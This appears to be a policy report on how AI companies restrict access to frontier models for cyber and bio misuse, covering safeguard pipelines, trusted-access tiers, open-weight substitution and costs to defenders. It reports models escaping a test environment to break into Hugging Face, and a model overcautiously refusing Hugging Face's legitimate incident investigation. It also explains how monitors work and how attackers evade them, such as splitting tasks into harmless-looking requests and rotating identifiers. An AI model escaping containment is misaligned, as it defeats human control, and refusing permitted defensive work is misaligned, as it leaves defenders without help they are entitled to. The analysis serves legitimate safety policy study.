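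Identity checks also make misuse harder, though how much is uncertain. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a blocked country, and it bans those who don't. Iranian propaganda workers had got past a weaker check, phone verification, by using foreign numbers. Another criminal in the report, a Russian speaker who had robbed hotel-booking companies, had software that completed identity checks on trading and marketplace sites. Document checks therefore deter people who have only their own documents, but are less effective against professionals.

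The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and every attempt failed. Anthropic has also seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. Withholding a model from nearly everyone seems to have worked better than trying to identify bad customers among millions.

Stricter safeguards on a publicly available model also had some effect. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains could use only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that those two models gave mostly clerical help. In both cases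 the restriction depended on the model and the subject, not the interface.

### Moving to another model

Zhipu's change of target is an example of substitution, which limits how much any one provider can reduce misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. The virologists' platform was built to send requests to a more permissive competitor when Claude would refuse them. When ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user returned a few weeks later and asked it to edit a progress report. The report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local machines, according to Axios.

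Attackers can instead use open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw. The value of these models to an attacker depends on how far they trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap in general ability averaged about three months. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks*, from spring 2026, says only that open models catch up "within months", and adds that the gap may be widening again.

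AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a more careful measurement for hacking. In mid-2026 the institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One test consisted of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the other test, a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

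The institute made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied after a small number of repeated requests. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Unlike many real networks, however, the simulated ones had no defenders watching them.

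The gap in biology is less clear, and AISI warns against applying its hacking result to other subjects. An older comparison comes from OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Even after training aimed at biology, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released about four months earlier.

Attackers can use open-weight models without owning the hardware to run them, because companies sell access by the message. Some of the models on offer have been retrained to refuse less. Venice, for example, offers a model it calls "uncensored", which is based on one from Mistral. Criminals sell similar services. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) records a tool for writing phishing emails and malicious code built on Mixtral, another open-weight Mistral model.

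### Whether a few months matter

Some conclude from this that restricting access only buys time. If anyone can download an equally capable model half a year later and remove its refusals, then withholding an API delays attackers by only a few months, while permanently inconveniencing honest developers. OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning in its cybersecurity action plan, where it writes that AI capable of serious hacking will almost certainly become available worldwide.

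Defenders can still use the time before attackers get a comparable model. A software company that uses the newest model to find a flaw can repair it before attackers are able to find it, and the repair lasts after attackers catch up. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announces special access for approved defenders for this reason. The argument is weaker where defences take longer to build. A company may fix a program within weeks, but a new vaccine rarely reaches the public within seven months.

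Each new closed model also reopens the gap, so attackers who rely on open weights are always some months behind. How much they miss depends on how fast the best models are improving. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. A four-month delay would matter more after an advance like that than in a year of slower progress. For much present-day crime, it may matter little. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as writing phishing messages, which older open models can already do.

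Restricting access might even lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones, because distillation helps them catch up. Zhipu makes GLM-5.2, the best open model in AISI's tests. Anthropic says that before releasing the next version, Zhipu used another American company's leading model to solve hacking exercises and collected the results for training. Closing the API would make such collection slower and more expensive, though developers could still share subscriptions or buy transcripts. Providers can also make each answer less useful for training by hiding the model's full reasoning, which they can do in an API as well as in a chat product. In an OpenAI experiment that 新智元 describes, models trained on a stronger model's full private reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than those trained on the summaries and final answers that users see.

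## How providers restrict models by product and by user

AI companies see far more misuse than they publish, so their release decisions are some evidence of how dangerous they think each form of access is. A company that believed API access gave attackers a large advantage would withhold its riskiest models from the API, or at least delay their release there. But a company may also launch a model in its chat product first to attract subscribers, or because it can't yet serve every developer who wants it. The reason the company gave, the length of the delay and the sales it lost can help distinguish these motives.

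### Capabilities that reached ChatGPT first

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for tens of minutes and combines what it finds. OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT, to Pro subscribers first (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The company linked the lack of an API version to its unfinished work on persuasion risks, then issued a correction saying the two were unrelated.

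The current system card, the safety report published with the model, gives reasons to doubt that an API would have added much to this risk. OpenAI thought deep research wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and needed too much computing power for mass persuasion. It also mentioned low rate limits, which it had chosen itself and could have loosened for an API. High running costs are a good commercial reason to start with a small group of paying subscribers. OpenAI later added deep research versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*.

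ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as combining deep research, a remote browser, a command line and connections to services such as Google Drive. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology, meaning that it might help novices create a biological threat.

Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* explains that OpenAI expected a weapons project to require weeks or months of repeated questions. OpenAI therefore looked for prolonged misuse in addition to blocking individual answers. Prolonged misuse is easier to detect in a chat product, where an account usually belongs to one person, but OpenAI can monitor API customers too. OpenAI also had an ordinary product reason to start in ChatGPT, since the agent relied on a computer OpenAI ran and accounts the user had connected. OpenAI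 now offers API customers separate tools with many of the same abilities.

The safety argument is clearer for coding and general models released since late 2025. OpenAI's risk framework has two upper levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

| Model | Cybersecurity level | First users | API access |
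|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Below High | Paid ChatGPT users, through Codex | Planned for the following weeks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High | Paid ChatGPT users | Full access held back |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High | Paid ChatGPT users | System card covered the API a day later |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | Approved security organisations | Planned within days, alongside ChatGPT |

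For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI said only that it was working towards "safely enabling" API access. It held back GPT-5.3-Codex because full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. This was a precaution, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that "API deployments require different safeguards".

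But Codex is an agent that works through long programming tasks. A subscriber could already have it search a stranger's code for flaws, but could not run thousands of copies from their own software, so holding back the API mainly limited the scale of misuse.

These delays could also have a commercial motive. Codex competes with coding tools whose makers buy models through APIs, and even a few weeks of exclusive access gives programmers a reason to subscribe to ChatGPT. In a forum thread titled *When is gpt-5.3-codex available in the API*, one developer asked how API use differed from any other use. Another guessed that sending many requests at once would let people search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, which is close to Fortune's explanation.

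GPT-6 Astra's release is better evidence of what OpenAI believes, because Astra was the most dangerous of the four models. According to the announcement quoted by 9to5Mac, a limited set of approved organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow in the coming days. If OpenAI had thought the chat product much safer, it would have held back Astra's API for longest.

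OpenAI had also delayed Astra's release by several weeks, which lost it sales in every product. The delay followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company announced in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and would slow its development. Because the delay lost sales, it is better evidence of real concern than a chat-first launch, which may have helped sales. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, so it had reasons beyond customer misuse to be careful. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, the company also wants to sell defensive security services, which it considers a critical source of revenue. A reputation for having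 a model too powerful for general release can help it sell them.

### How OpenAI checks cybersecurity requests

If someone asks a model to find a flaw in a company's login server and write a program that exploits it, the model may refuse even without a filter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra is trained to be stricter with high-risk users, so two people who send the same words may get different answers.

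If the model starts to help, a fast classifier checks whether the exchange concerns cybersecurity. Most traffic doesn't, so only a minority goes to a second, slower monitor, which reasons about the answer, assigns it to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that, for users outside the company's trusted access programme, this monitor also restricts large-scale automated searches for flaws and the linking of several exploits into one attack. Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's internal activity.

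OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes checks that run in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The user may notice only a pause. When OpenAI withholds an answer, it suggests trying a narrower request with a defensive purpose, but warns that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable.

In the next stage, OpenAI automatically reviews accounts whose suspicious activity passes a threshold, and sometimes a person reviews them too. OpenAI can then add monitoring, block more requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove access to advanced cyber abilities or close the account. The thresholds and responses vary by product.

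OpenAI first rerouted some Codex users' requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company told affected users to verify themselves on a ChatGPT page to regain access to the model. One affected user complained that OpenAI was locking people out over false alarms.

In the API, the customer's software receives an error, and OpenAI may suspend access to the model for seven days. Who loses access depends on whether the customer sends a code for each end user, which OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* calls a "safety identifier". Suppose a programming platform has 50,000 users and one of them is preparing to break into a computer system. If the platform sends identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, all 50,000 may lose access to the model for a week.

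Honest platforms therefore have a strong reason to send identifiers, but a criminal reseller could evade suspensions by giving a customer a new identifier whenever OpenAI suspended the old one. OpenAI would then have to notice that the reseller's whole account was suspicious, for example because hundreds of supposedly different people were attacking the same network.

OpenAI also monitors for actions by the model that nobody authorised, which is a separate problem from misuse. According to OpenAI, when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, but in the API the task stops. An API customer's automated program may have no person available to review the action.

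### What zero data retention removes

Hospitals, law firms and banks often don't want an AI company to keep their documents, so eligible API customers can ask for zero data retention. OpenAI also offers this for Astra, subject to approval.

Without stored conversations, a reviewer can't look up the context of an earlier request. OpenAI also can't search old traffic when it discovers a new jailbreak, and it has less evidence for deciding whether a suspension was a mistake. It compensates by blocking suspicious requests individually, sometimes after the customer has received part of the answer. It may still limit an account's access if the account passes the threshold for suspicious activity, so it evidently keeps some count of warnings.

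Blocking individual requests is a poor substitute for reviewing stored conversations when an attacker splits a task into harmless-looking parts. If a project takes 100 requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, the attacker has about a 61% chance of completing all of them without a block. If one request is blocked, an investigator with access to stored conversations could read the other 99 and perhaps recognise the project. Under zero data retention, the investigator could not do this because the provider would not have kept those requests.

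In this respect, a chat product can give the provider more information than an API. However, OpenAI has to approve these customers, so an anonymous attacker can't just select the option. The greater danger is a trusted intermediary that passes on requests from people OpenAI has never approved, as happened to Anthropic with the platform for virologists.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through the API, it tried to recover some of the lost information by making arrangements with customers that handled a lot of cybersecurity or coding work. Some let OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, while others share information about threats instead. A provider could go further and refuse zero data retention for its most dangerous models, while still offering the API to customers who accept monitoring.

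### Trusted access

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme, now called Daybreak, gives approved people more help with security work. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for work that closely resembles an attack. Anthropic similarly divides its strongest models, keeping Claude Mythos for approved users and selling Claude Fable to everyone.

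| Programme or model | What it gives | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | General models for code review, malware analysis, incident response and testing of repairs | Approval for a particular user or organisation, model and product |
| Daybreak Red | Specialist models, and help with writing exploits and testing defences by attacking them | Separate approval and set-up |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A specialist model at the Critical level | Approval, plus a list of permitted network addresses |
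| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's model for life-science research | Approval as a research customer |
| Claude Fable | Strong general abilities with strict cyber safeguards | An ordinary account |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic's most advanced cyber abilities | Anthropic's approval |

OpenAI approves users for Daybreak only in a particular product or project. A security company might get approval for one API project and still face the standard refusals in another, or in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, even an approved user has to switch the programme on for a request before the model refuses less. These restrictions limit the damage if an employee misuses the access or an outsider takes over an unrelated account. They also mean that OpenAI still restricts access by product even when it approves individual users.

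GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so someone who steals a key would also have to send requests through the customer's network. This doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside that network or a dishonest employee.

OpenAI has recently raised the requirements for getting fewer refusals. With GPT-6 Astra, someone with Blue access could qualify if their organisation had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and reduce refusals only for requests made under Red. A defender who upgrades to the newest model may therefore get less help unless they obtain the higher approval.

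OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes asking users in the higher tiers to prove their identity, make legal declarations about how they will use the model, secure their own systems, report abuse and accept monitoring. These demands would increase for models that are more powerful or refuse less.

Vetting also makes close monitoring practical. If a provider could review 1,000 accounts thoroughly each month, it could cover every customer in a vetted programme of 1,000, but only one in 10,000 users of a chat product with ten million users. The provider can also hold an approved company responsible under a contract.

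Customers still bear much of the responsibility, because Daybreak controls access to the model but not the tools they connect to it. OpenAI advises API customers to check each sensitive action against the work they have permission to do, keep logs, and block actions when no reviewer is available. If a security tester skips these steps, an approved model could attack the wrong company's server.

Anthropic went furthest in restricting access by user when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. In its action plan that month, OpenAI criticised confining such models to "a very small number of approved partners", which fits Anthropic's approach, although the plan did not name the company. OpenAI argued that attackers would not wait and that hospitals, water companies and local governments needed help too. Many of these organisations can't run an advanced model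 themselves, so OpenAI proposed to help them through security contractors and government programmes.

Two months later, Anthropic released what Axios calls a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative". The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Both offer the public a very capable model with strict cyber safeguards and reserve fuller cyber abilities for approved customers.

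### What the restrictions cost defenders

Defenders and attackers often need the same information. Someone repairing a flaw may have to know exactly how an exploit works, and someone investigating a break-in has to examine the intruder's code. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model mistakes their work for an attack.

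Bianco's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. The company asked its usual cloud-hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. Forlini identifies the overcautious models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response to the break-in. Hugging Face could switch because its business is hosting open models, and most companies would have had more trouble.

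Bianco concludes that security teams should measure how often their models refuse requests and keep a less restricted model in reserve. The advice is sensible for anyone who depends on a model in an emergency, but Bianco bases the argument largely on one incident and gives no general refusal rate. Bianco also goes too far in treating attackers as if they faced no disadvantage, since those who rely on open-weight models work with older capabilities, as Hugging Face had to.

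Offering the best models only through chat products could hinder large security teams more than some attackers. Investigating a break-in can mean examining thousands of log entries, and a security team needs API access so that its software can send them to a model. An attacker writing a single piece of malware may need only a chat page.

Trusted access is meant to solve this problem, but it only helps people who arranged it in advance. A small company that discovers an intruder on Saturday night may not have time to apply. Even after approval, it may have to wait for the newest model, because OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to Blue. OpenAI also requires individuals to pass identity and account-security checks. Some honest people can't pass such checks because they lack the right documents or live in a country the provider doesn't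 serve, and others don't want to share their documents.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and promised to adjust them. Customers can appeal to its support staff. OpenAI expects the API checks to affect only a small part of traffic, but it gives no figure, and that part could still include a large share of security work.

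The company also consulted a panel of security experts about what to restrict in GPT-5.5. They advised it to leave most vulnerability research open to everyone when people test their own systems, public code or a laboratory network, and when the result is a repair or a way to detect attacks. They thought some more advanced work was too sensitive for general release but should remain available to verified defenders. Under this approach, many people would not need to apply for access, but the model would have to rely on users' own claims that they own the systems they test.

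OpenAI sets the criteria for trusted access, approves applicants and hears appeals, although according to the GPT-5.5 system card, trusted access lets defenders work without OpenAI having to "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". OpenAI's plan to reach smaller organisations through contractors would spread some of these decisions, but would also put another company between OpenAI and the user, making the user's activity harder to trace.

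Independent researchers fit these programmes less well than security companies do. Someone testing whether a safeguard works isn't defending a particular network and may have no employer to vouch for them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the Red models don't support fine-tuning, so even an approved researcher couldn't use the service to repeat the fine-tuning experiments that exposed weak safeguards in earlier models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the British AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, versions that refused less so they could measure its hacking abilities. Researchers without such an arrangement have to rely largely on what the institutes and companies choose to publish.
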